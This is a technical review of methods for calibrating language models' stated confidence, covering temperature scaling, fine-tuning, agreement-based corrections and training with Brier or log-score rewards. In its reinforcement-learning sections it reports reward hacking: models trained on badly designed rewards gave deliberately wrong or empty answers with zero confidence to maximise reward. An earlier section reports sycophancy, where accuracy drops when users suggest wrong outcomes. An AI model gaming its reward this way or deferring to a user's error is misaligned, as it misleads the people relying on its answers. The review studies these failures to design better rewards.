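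The differences are small, and the published tables give no standard errors. Each dataset contributed at most 550 test conversations. If the squared errors on single conversations have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over the three hard datasets has a standard error of about 0.4 points on the scale used here. A skill of 4.5% is a difference of about 1 point, so it is probably more than sampling noise. The overall lead of 0.7% is less than 0.2 points and could easily be due to chance. The hard split also has only three datasets, which adds uncertainty that testing more conversations from each would not remove.

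The models also generated text differently. The researchers let the 70B model sample its written forecasts at random, but had the 7B model tuned on more data always choose its most likely token, because random sampling gave extremely variable forecasts. Random variation in a forecast adds its variance to the expected Brier score. If the 70B model's forecasts for the same conversation had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would add 1 point to its expected score and explain nearly all of the 4.5%. Sampling is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the version tuned on less data also sampled at random and still had a skill of 2.1%.

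Corrected scores for each split would help explain the reversal, but Sicilia and colleagues published only the average over all three. The −6.9% could come from poor calibration or from signals that no longer predicted how conversations ended. Only the first might be fixable with a few hundred graded conversations.

All the models date from 2023, and much stronger ones now exist. The study also has no human forecasters for comparison. GPT-4's best skill score, measured against always predicting the average, was 8.5%, and nobody knows whether a perceptive person could reach 10% or 40% from the same partial conversations.

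### Later work

Later studies have partly filled the gap on human performance. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, had nine volunteers read Reddit debates one comment at a time and raise an alert if they expected a personal attack. In their second round, the volunteers were right about 70% of the time, about as often as the best model, but raised false alarms in only 16% of civil conversations, compared with 36% for the model. The 16% is 7 out of 45 judgements, so it is imprecise. The volunteers gave no probabilities, so there is still no human Brier score for this task.

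The volunteers seemed to wait when they expected tempers to cool. To imitate this, Kim and colleagues used a model to simulate ten possible next replies and held back an alert if more than seven of them brought the estimated risk below the threshold. On the full test set, false alarms fell from 34% to 27% with no change in accuracy, but the system caught fewer real attacks. The underlying probability model was the same throughout, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

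Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, changed the target to what the speakers believed, such as how sure one stranger was of liking another after a video call. After a linear correction, people's estimates explained 2.7% of the variation, and those of seven language models explained 0.5% on average. Across the study's three datasets, correcting the log-odds as in the 2024 study failed badly, while a linear correction of the probabilities worked slightly better than always predicting the same value. The 2024 formula is therefore not a safe default for every kind of forecast.

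Other follow-ups examined a bias found in the original study. GPT-4 had underestimated the chance of unhappy endings, such as personal attacks, by 11 points, and the 70B model by 6. Sicilia and colleagues suspected that preference tuning trains models to avoid predicting conflict. In *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024), models from the Mistral and Qwen families also predicted too few personal attacks, but two Llama 3.1 models did not do so consistently, so preference tuning alone can't explain the bias.

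That study fitted the scale-and-bias correction on only 50 conversations per dataset. The average bias shrank from −20 points to +3, but this average includes some large overcorrections. On Reddit debates, the Mixtral model went from underpredicting attacks by 22 points to overpredicting them by 36.

A user's opinion can also distort a forecast. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) tested newer models on four of the eight datasets and measured each model's confidence in its own prediction. When a simulated user suggested the wrong outcome, accuracy fell by 21 to 45 points, depending on the model. With a mix of user behaviours, the confidences had a Brier skill between −0.6% and 1.0% after the ordinary correction. Letting the correction's scale and bias depend on whether the user had made a suggestion, and how confidently,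 raised the skill of token probabilities to 5.0%, but only when the user's stated confidence was well calibrated. When it was not, the skill was 0.2%.

Other groups have mostly predicted personal attacks and measured accuracy. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 models on 19,578 Reddit conversations. The best, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for a much smaller network from 2019. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) applies the task to programmers' discussions on GitHub and has a language model summarise how a conversation is developing before making a prediction.

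In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) generated several possible continuations of each conversation and predicted the ending that most of them reached. This applies the agreement method to events instead of answers, and it improved accuracy on standard tests. Kim and colleagues tried a simpler version on conversations as they unfolded, simulating one reply at a time and averaging the resulting forecasts. Accuracy was 70.2%, slightly below the 70.9% without simulation.

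## Correcting confidence with data from one domain

Developers can correct a model's confidence after tuning, or change the tuning so that the model needs less correction. Either way, they usually use graded answers from one domain. Whether the result works in other domains depends on whether the model's raw scores relate to correctness in the same way there.

### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling is the simplest common correction. The developer takes labelled questions that played no part in tuning, records the model's raw score $z_j$ for each option, and divides every score by a constant $T$ before applying the softmax:

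$$p_j(T) = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the options stays the same, so the model gives the same answers as before and its accuracy does not change. The developer then picks the $T$ with the lowest log score on the $n$ labelled questions:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,c_i}(T),$$

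where $c_i$ is the correct option of question $i$. With $\beta = 1/T$, the derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_j p_{ij}z_{ij} - z_{i,c_i}\Big).$$

The inner sum is the average raw score of the options, weighted by their probabilities. If a model puts too much probability on its highest-scoring options, this sum exceeds the correct option's raw score on average, and lowering $\beta$ (raising $T$) improves the log score. The second derivative is the average variance of the raw scores under the model's probabilities, so it is never negative, and a simple search finds the best $\beta$.

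Suppose a model answers 100 science questions with two options each. On 60 of them, its answer leads the other option by 6 in raw score, and 57 of those answers are right. On the other 40, the lead is 2, and 29 are right. At temperature $T$, a lead of $d$ gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, so the uncorrected confidences ($T = 1$) are 99.8% and 88%. The best temperature is about 2, which lowers them to 95% and 73%, almost exactly the accuracy in each group.

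On 100 contract-law questions, the model has the same two leads, one on 60 questions and the other on 40, but it answers only 42 of the 60 and 22 of the 40 correctly.

| Temperature | Average confidence in both domains | Log score on science (86% right) | Log score on law (64% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.452 | 1.492 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.354 | 0.874 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.494 | 0.642 |

The temperature fitted on science helps on law but leaves the model 22 points overconfident there. A temperature of 7 suits law but gives a worse log score on science than no correction. No single value works for both, because a lead of 6 corresponds to a 95% chance of being right on science and 70% on law. If the model's leads had shrunk on law in line with its accuracy, the science temperature would have worked there too.

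Real models vary in how well a temperature transfers. Jin and colleagues tested three other chat models on the same exam questions as the Llama model described earlier. The table gives ECE.

| Chat model | Uncorrected | Temperature from outside the exams | Temperature from other exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
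| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The outside temperature worked nearly as well as the exam temperature for OLMo, improved Mistral's calibration a little and worsened calibration for the other two models. For Llama, the outside temperature may have been below 1, which would have made an overconfident model even more overconfident, or it may have been high enough to make the model underconfident. ECE alone can't distinguish these cases.

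### Tuning on one exam and testing on others

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of every answer by the same rule, whereas tuning methods can in principle lower a model's confidence specifically on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

Bayesian adapters try to do this by averaging. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights $W$ unchanged and learns a small update $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. A few thousand exam questions don't determine this update precisely. A Bayesian adapter therefore keeps a probability distribution $q$ over possible updates $\theta$ and averages their predictions:

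$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Adam Yang and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA in 2023. It tunes the adapter as usual, then estimates the spread of $q$ from how sharply the loss rises around the solution. BLoB, a later method, learns the centre and spread together during tuning.

Suppose three plausible updates give an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. The average is 0.78, so their disagreement lowers the confidence. Because $-\ln$ is convex, the log score of the averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the three log scores. But if all three updates assign high probability to the same wrong answer, averaging does not help.

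Studies of these adapters often tune a model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then test it on nearby and more distant data. The nearby data are the easy and challenge parts of ARC, another school-science collection, and the distant data are subjects from MMLU. Laplace-LoRA and BLoB were mainly developed on Llama 2 7B, a base model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, used the same design with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Their main comparison has no Bayesian adapter, but it includes an ensemble of three separately tuned models, which, like a Bayesian adapter, averages over different weights. Their own method, CogCalib, has versions that use label smoothing or an entropy penalty.

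| Test | Accuracy, plain tuning | ECE, plain tuning | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | CogCalib, smoothing | CogCalib, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (in-domain) | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.073 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1% | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.146 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| MMLU business | 79.2% | 0.184 | 0.161 | 0.141 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
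| MMLU culture | 79.5% | 0.176 | 0.167 | 0.153 | 0.103 | 0.035 |
| MMLU history | 77.6% | 0.192 | 0.174 | 0.160 | 0.121 | 0.063 |
| MMLU psychology | 73.5% | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.148 | 0.095 |

If the plainly tuned model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, its average confidence was 96% on OpenBookQA and 97% on psychology, so it barely changed even though accuracy was 11 points lower on psychology.

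The ensemble nearly halved ECE in-domain but cut it by only 13% to 23% on the four MMLU subjects. This is some evidence that averaging helps less on out-of-domain questions, perhaps because the three models started from the same weights and so made many of the same mistakes. Temperature scaling did little even in-domain, which is surprising for a correction fitted on 500 OpenBookQA questions, so the comparison may understate what a well-fitted temperature can do.

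CogCalib builds on Wang and colleagues' finding that when they tuned Llama only on questions it could already answer, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. When they tuned it on questions it could not yet answer, accuracy and confidence rose together. Deleting a quarter of the questions it could already answer improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

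The method instead keeps all the questions and treats the known ones differently:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_c + \alpha\, I\, L_{\text{cal}},$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, $L_{\text{cal}}$ is a term that discourages high confidence, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The indicator $I$ is 1 if $-\ln p_c$ is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The log score thus has a second use here, as a sign of which questions the model already knows.

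Which version of CogCalib is better depends on where the test questions come from. Smoothing had the lower ECE on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, but the entropy penalty did better on ARC-Challenge and all four MMLU subjects. A developer who chose by the in-domain score would get an ECE of 0.098 on business questions instead of 0.038.

The entropy version may have done well on distant subjects partly because it was underconfident in-domain. Its accuracy fell from 86% on OpenBookQA to 79% on ARC-Challenge, yet its ECE fell too. This would happen if the harder questions brought its accuracy down closer to its confidence, even if the model had not learned to assign lower confidence to the questions it would get wrong.

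*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* addresses the same growth in confidence by saving a copy of the model early in tuning, when calibration is best. Later training penalizes the model for moving too far from the early copy's predictions. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after tuning on ARC-Easy. The paper does not describe this model as instruction-tuned.

| Test | Plain tuning: accuracy, ECE | Anchored to the early copy: accuracy, ECE |
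|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (in-domain) | 92.8%, 0.065 | 92.7%, 0.017 |
| SciQ | 92.4%, 0.067 | 92.2%, 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8%, 0.183 | 77.6%, 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1%, 0.254 | 73.1%, 0.125 |

SciQ comes from a different source than ARC-Easy, but the plainly tuned model had about the same accuracy and ECE on both. Its calibration got much worse only where its accuracy fell. The early anchor halved the calibration error on the two harder sets, but the remaining error was still about 10 points.

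Both studies measure accuracy and versions of ECE, but not the log score. Their results therefore don't show how much the remaining confident errors would harm someone who needs near-certainty.

### Tuning compared with temperature scaling

Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on four preference-tuned chat models. Their "calibration-aware fine-tuning" trains the model on 3,000 exam questions with $-\ln p_c$, the log score of the correct letter, as the loss. Adding an explicit penalty for ECE gave similar results, so they left it out. The tuning questions came from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a set of medical entrance exams, and ARC-Challenge was the held-out test. The table gives in-domain ECE first, then held-out ECE.

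| Chat model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 → 0.121 | 0.113 → 0.068 | 0.024 → 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.085 | 0.060 → 0.022 | 0.038 → 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.133 | 0.067 → 0.116 | 0.054 → 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.132 | 0.080 → 0.099 | 0.065 → 0.042 |

For Llama, tuning worked far better than temperature scaling in-domain, but the two did about equally well on the held-out test. That test was also easier, with the uncorrected model's accuracy rising from 62% to 78% and its ECE falling from 0.195 to 0.121. A fairer measure is therefore the share of the uncorrected ECE that each method removed. Tuning removed 88% in-domain but only 43% on the held-out test, while temperature scaling removed 42% and 44%, respectively.

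The other models don't share this pattern. Temperature scaling did better on Vicuna's held-out test, and tuning did much better on OLMo's and Mistral's. Averaged over all four models, tuning removed 65% of the held-out error and temperature scaling 35%.

Even the in-domain advantage of tuning is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues fitted the temperature to minimise ECE instead of the log score. In 2026, Jin and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, repeated the comparison on a similar mix of exams and got the opposite result. For the same Llama model, in-domain ECE was 0.022 with temperature scaling and 0.241 with tuning. With tuning, it was also about 0.24 for the other three models.

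One plausible reason is that the 2026 team tuned harder. They used different training settings, and their tuned Vicuna gained 12 points of accuracy, compared with one point in 2025. Xiao and colleagues had already found that calibration got worse when they pushed accuracy higher. When they also trained Llama to predict the text of the questions, its in-domain accuracy rose to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090. The extra accuracy did not transfer to ARC-Challenge, where this version and the simpler one both scored 80%. How long and how hard a developer tunes may therefore matter more than the method.

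Jin and colleagues' own method, CALM, moves the fitting of temperatures into training. It gives each token $v$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_v$ and shift $l_v$, so that

$$p_v \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{z_v}{\tau_v} + l_v\right).$$

Training is then bilevel, meaning that it solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to adjust the model's weights to minimise the log score for the current temperatures and shifts. The outer problem is to adjust the temperatures and shifts to maximise the entropy of the model's predictions on separate questions, which spreads the probability more evenly. An exact solution would need second derivatives for billions of weights, so the method approximates it with ordinary gradients.

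The outer problem doesn't need correct answers, so it depends less on one domain's labels. But like label smoothing, maximising entropy lowers confidence whether or not the answers are right. This suits overconfident chat models but could harm underconfident ones.

After training on general instructions, CALM lowered ECE on the exams for all four models, from 0.178 to 0.105 for Llama and from 0.335 to 0.082 for Mistral. Mistral's accuracy also fell, from 60% to 52%. The researchers chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level, so a loss of this size was allowed. Oddly, training on exam questions gave Llama and Mistral a higher ECE on the exams (0.175 and 0.253) than training on general instructions did. Results for both models also varied considerably between repeated runs, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

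CALM had a smaller but cleaner success in the test from PopQA to TriviaQA, which both use free-form answers. It reduced the four models' average calibration error on TriviaQA, measured by agreement among samples, from 0.085 to 0.067. The 2025 tuning method raised it to 0.111, even with the best of three settings for each model.

### Corrections that use agreement or hidden states

A user with no graded answers can fit a correction to agreement instead. In the method of Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, the model answers each calibration question twice. Let $B$ be 1 if the answers agree and 0 if not, and let $S$ be the probability that a new sample would agree with the first answer. One comparison says little about $S$ for that question. But for all first answers with the same original confidence $U$,

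$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U],$$

so averaging over many questions shows how confidence relates to agreement. The method fits a step function that never decreases as $U$ rises, and afterwards needs only one answer per question.

This method lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 across nine reasoning models and five datasets when calibration and test questions came from the same source. A second version first learns a new score from the model's hidden state. The next table shows ECE and Brier scores for tests where the sources differed.

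| Shift | Token probability | Token probability, corrected | Learned score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages | 0.135, 0.169 | 0.081, 0.153 | 0.076, 0.139 |
| Between mathematics datasets | 0.101, 0.127 | 0.140, 0.153 | 0.095, 0.126 |
| Between question-answering datasets | 0.290, 0.315 | 0.180, 0.257 | 0.157, 0.244 |

On mathematics, correcting the token probabilities gave worse results than leaving them alone. Zollo and colleagues suggest that token probability relates to agreement differently in the two datasets, which is the same problem as in the temperature example. Here, a user can often avoid it by refitting the correction on questions from the new domain, which don't need to be graded.

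Agreement between a model's samples also has to match its accuracy. Even with 100 samples per question, agreement had an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on question answering. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its samples still agree, and more ungraded data can't reveal the mistake.

Hidden states carry information about correctness, but a probe trained on them may not work in another domain. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained probes on five instruction-tuned models to predict, before the model answers, whether it will be correct. Kale trained some probes directly on graded answers and others, called distilled, to match the output of a probe that uses the model's state after it has answered. The table shows ECE with 500 training examples.

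| Test questions | Direct probe | Distilled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.225 | 0.186 |
| Another dataset in the same domain | 0.306 | 0.273 |
| Another domain | 0.601 | 0.561 |

The domains were factual recall, logic and mathematics. When probes were trained on one domain and tested on another, ECE stayed between 0.55 and 0.63 whether they had 25 training examples or 500, so more data from another domain did not improve calibration.

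Always reporting 50% would have given a lower ECE than any of the averages in the table. Its ECE would be at most 0.15, because Kale balanced the datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. A constant 50% is also always 0.5 away from the outcome. Between domains, the probes' confidence was further away than that on average, since the average distance between confidence and outcome is never smaller than ECE. The probe that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA did much better on some held-out datasets, but those also contained only factual questions.

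### Learning how to correct from many tasks

A calibrator trained on many tasks can learn how to use a few examples from a new task. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, train one for classification prompts that include labelled examples. The language model predicts the label of each example from the ones before it, which shows how often it is right and how confident it is when wrong. A small network takes these results and the model's confidence on the new question, and outputs the probability that the new answer is right.

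The researchers trained the network on ten tasks and three models, then tested it on new tasks and new models. The table gives the average ECE when the examples are chosen at random. The temperature column gives the result for the better of two ways to fit a temperature to the same examples.

| New model | Uncorrected | Temperature | Trained calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
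| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

The first three rows cover eight new tasks and the Gemini row covers four. The calibrator also lowered the average Brier score of the three open models from 0.432 to 0.381, so their overall forecasts improved along with their ECE. It can slightly worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On a set of product reviews, it raised Qwen's ECE from 0.049 to 0.054, while temperature scaling raised it to at least 0.070.

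The calibrator's success is consistent with the failure of Kale's probes. The probes had to predict correctness in the new domain without having been trained on internal states from it. Dhar and colleagues give their calibrator a few graded answers from the new task, and its inputs are probabilities and past errors, which mean the same thing in every task. When they added representations of the text, average ECE on new tasks rose from 0.054 to 0.085. In this report's terms, their method is a corrected held-out test with a very small labelled sample. It applies only to tasks with a fixed set of labels.

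### How much labelled data a correction needs

A single temperature needs little data. For $n$ labelled questions, the standard error of the fitted $\beta$ is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\beta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\bar v}},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average variance of the raw scores under the corrected probabilities. In the contract-law example, $\bar v$ is about 5 and the best $\beta$ is about 0.14. The table shows where the average confidence would end up about two times in three, when the true accuracy is 64%.

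| Labelled law questions | Average confidence after fitting |
|---|---|
| 20 | 54% to 73% |
| 100 | 60% to 69% |
| 400 | 62% to 67% |

Twenty law questions give only a rough correction, but it would usually be much better than using the temperature fitted on science questions, which put average confidence at 86%. With a few hundred law questions, the typical error falls to two or three percentage points.

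The experiments broadly support this. Fitting a temperature to only the five to eight labelled examples in Gemini's prompts removed about a third to a half of its calibration error. Kale's probes, which have many more parameters, kept improving with up to 300 or 400 examples from the same dataset. For conversation forecasts, a two-parameter correction fitted on 50 graded conversations sometimes overcorrected badly.

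More flexible corrections need more data. With 5 to 15 labelled examples, Dhar and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.111 for isotonic regression, which fits a free-form increasing curve, and 0.086 for beta calibration, which fits a curve with a few parameters. Their pre-trained calibrator had an average ECE of 0.054. A user with fewer than about 100 graded answers from the new domain should probably fit only a temperature and set aside other graded answers to check whether it helped.

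## Training a model with a scoring rule as its reward

Developers can also use a scoring rule as a training reward, as Sicilia and colleagues did for conversation forecasts, to teach the model to state good confidences along with its answers. Most attempts build on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Developers don't have to supply the right confidence for each answer, because a proper score gives the best expected reward to an honest confidence.

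### Why correctness alone rewards guessing

The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's best answer has a 5% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.05, whereas "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so training does nothing to keep that confidence accurate.

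*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a SimpleQA question about who won an oceanography award. A model trained on correctness alone named the wrong person with 100% confidence. A model trained with the paper's reward was also wrong, but its confidence was 25%.

### Correctness minus squared error

Their reward subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $q$ from the outcome $y$:

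$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If the stated confidence is honest, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.81, and one with a 60% chance has an expected reward of 0.36.

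However, the incentive to be right is weaker on hard questions, where confidence tends to be lower. At confidence $q$, the reward is $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, a difference of $2q$. This difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%. Under the standard reward, it is always 1.

The correctness term is essential because, with squared error alone, the model could get a perfect reward of zero by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. An honest answer would earn $-p(1-p)$. Damani and colleagues tried squared error alone on a model they had already trained for accuracy. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and Brier score both fell to zero.

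### How the log score can reward wrong answers

If the log score replaces squared error, an honest answer earns $p - H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome.

| Chance of being right | Reward with squared error | Reward with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

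A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Under the log score, an honest attempt earns less than that on average when $p$, the probability that it is correct, is below about 0.65. When $p$ is below $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$, a small increase in $p$ lowers the expected reward.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. If a right answer earns $\lambda$ points before the penalty, then at every confidence $q$, the penalty for being right must not exceed the penalty for being wrong by more than $\lambda$. For squared error, this excess is $1-2q$, which is never more than 1. For the log score, it is $\ln[(1-q)/q]$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Clipping limits the excess, so a larger $\lambda$ can then meet the condition. With a clipping limit of 0.01, the excess is at most 4.6, so $\lambda = 4.6$ would be enough.

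The researchers built a toy task to test the prediction. Each of five options had a different, unknown probability of being drawn, and the model saw up to five past draws before predicting the next one. It could also answer −1, which was never correct, and report zero confidence. After training on 10,000 examples, a model rewarded with squared error was right 34.4% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.22. A model rewarded with the log score answered −1 on nearly every example. Its accuracy was 0%, and its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.

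The task made this failure easy because its prompt described the strategy of giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The log-score model did not collapse on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. It answered 59.5% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 62.1% and 0.21 for the squared-error model. The incentive to fail probably existed there too, because the squared-error model answered only 44% of questions like the training ones correctly. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and a model that almost never uses this strategy may not discover that it increases the reward.

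### From HotpotQA to six other datasets

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The Brier-trained model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence in the answer.

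They compared it with a model trained on correctness alone, and with a separate classifier that estimated whether that model's answers were right. The classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained with the log score. The held-out tests were TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA, and the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH-500.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier | ECE | Held-out: accuracy | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
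|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Correctness-only training lowered the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but this reflected more correct answers rather than better calibration. On the held-out datasets, the model's accuracy hardly changed but its confidence rose, so its score got worse. After training, its Brier scores of 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the held-out datasets matched its error rates of 37% and 46%. This happens when a model is almost always 100% confident, because a right answer then scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1.

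The classifier nearly matched the Brier-trained model on HotpotQA (0.22 against 0.21) but not on the held-out datasets (0.27 against 0.21). Almost all of the held-out gap comes from SimpleQA, where the classifier scored 0.53 and the Brier-trained model 0.24. Without SimpleQA, the averages would be about 0.22 and 0.21. The Brier-trained model was still better at telling right answers from wrong ones on the other datasets, as measured by AUROC.

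The Brier-trained model still had an average held-out ECE of 0.21. Its confidence seems to have changed too little from one dataset to another. If it was overconfident at every confidence level on SimpleQA and underconfident at every level on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, and 61% on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. Using the model's accuracy on each dataset as the forecast for every question in that dataset would have given an average Brier score of 0.17, which is better than the model's, so its confidences were less useful than knowing how hard each dataset was.

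CommonsenseQA is also the only dataset where correctness-only training gave a better Brier score (0.09 against 0.17). The model trained this way expressed certainty in nearly all its answers, and it scored well here because nearly all of them were right. Testing on CommonsenseQA alone would have made the worse calibrated model look better.

The reward improved the Brier score more than the written analysis did. When the Brier-trained model had to skip the analysis, its held-out score rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone only lowered its score from 0.46 to 0.41.

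The result also held for an instruction-tuned model, OLMo 2 7B. Its held-out Brier score was 0.48 before this training, 0.48 after correctness-only training and 0.22 after training with the Brier reward. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 0.28 after correctness-only training and 0.17 after training with the Brier reward.

### A smaller advantage after training on mathematics

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems and on five held-out datasets, which now included HotpotQA.

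| | Mathematics: Brier | Held-out: accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 47.8% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 0.28 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| With classifier trained on log score | 0.15 | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| With classifier trained on squared error | 0.15 | 52.5% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brier reward | 0.17 | 50.9% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Brier reward after warm-up | 0.14 | 43.8% | 0.24 | 0.18 |

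Here the model trained with the Brier reward did slightly worse than both classifiers in-domain, and its Brier score on held-out data only matched the better classifier's. The classifier trained on squared error beat the log-score one on held-out data, but after HotpotQA training it had done worse (0.32 against 0.27). Two training sets are too few to tell which loss gives a classifier that transfers better.

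The model in the last row was first trained to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It had the best Brier scores but lost seven points of held-out accuracy. The researchers found that it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number instead. Adding one sentence to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, with a Brier score of 0.25. Most of the lost accuracy was therefore due to a formatting habit from mathematics.

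### Rewarding only the confidence

The log score cannot encourage deliberate mistakes if the reward does not affect the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They treat the answer as fixed and apply a clipped log score only to the confidence. They trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. Its accuracy there stayed at 63%, while its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

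They tested the trained model on two held-out datasets.

| | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUROC | MedQA (medical exams): ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.282 | 0.54 | 0.448 | 0.51 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.482 | 0.54 | 0.210 | 0.55 |
| Log-score reward | 0.293 | 0.64 | 0.115 | 0.66 |

Calibration improved greatly on the medical questions, but ECE on CommonsenseQA was unchanged. The model's errors in confidence on CommonsenseQA may still have changed direction. The researchers describe the model before training as mostly overconfident, but the trained model was underconfident on at least some answers. It got 71.6% of the questions right, so even 100% confidence in every answer would have given it an ECE of only 0.284, and its actual ECE was 0.293.

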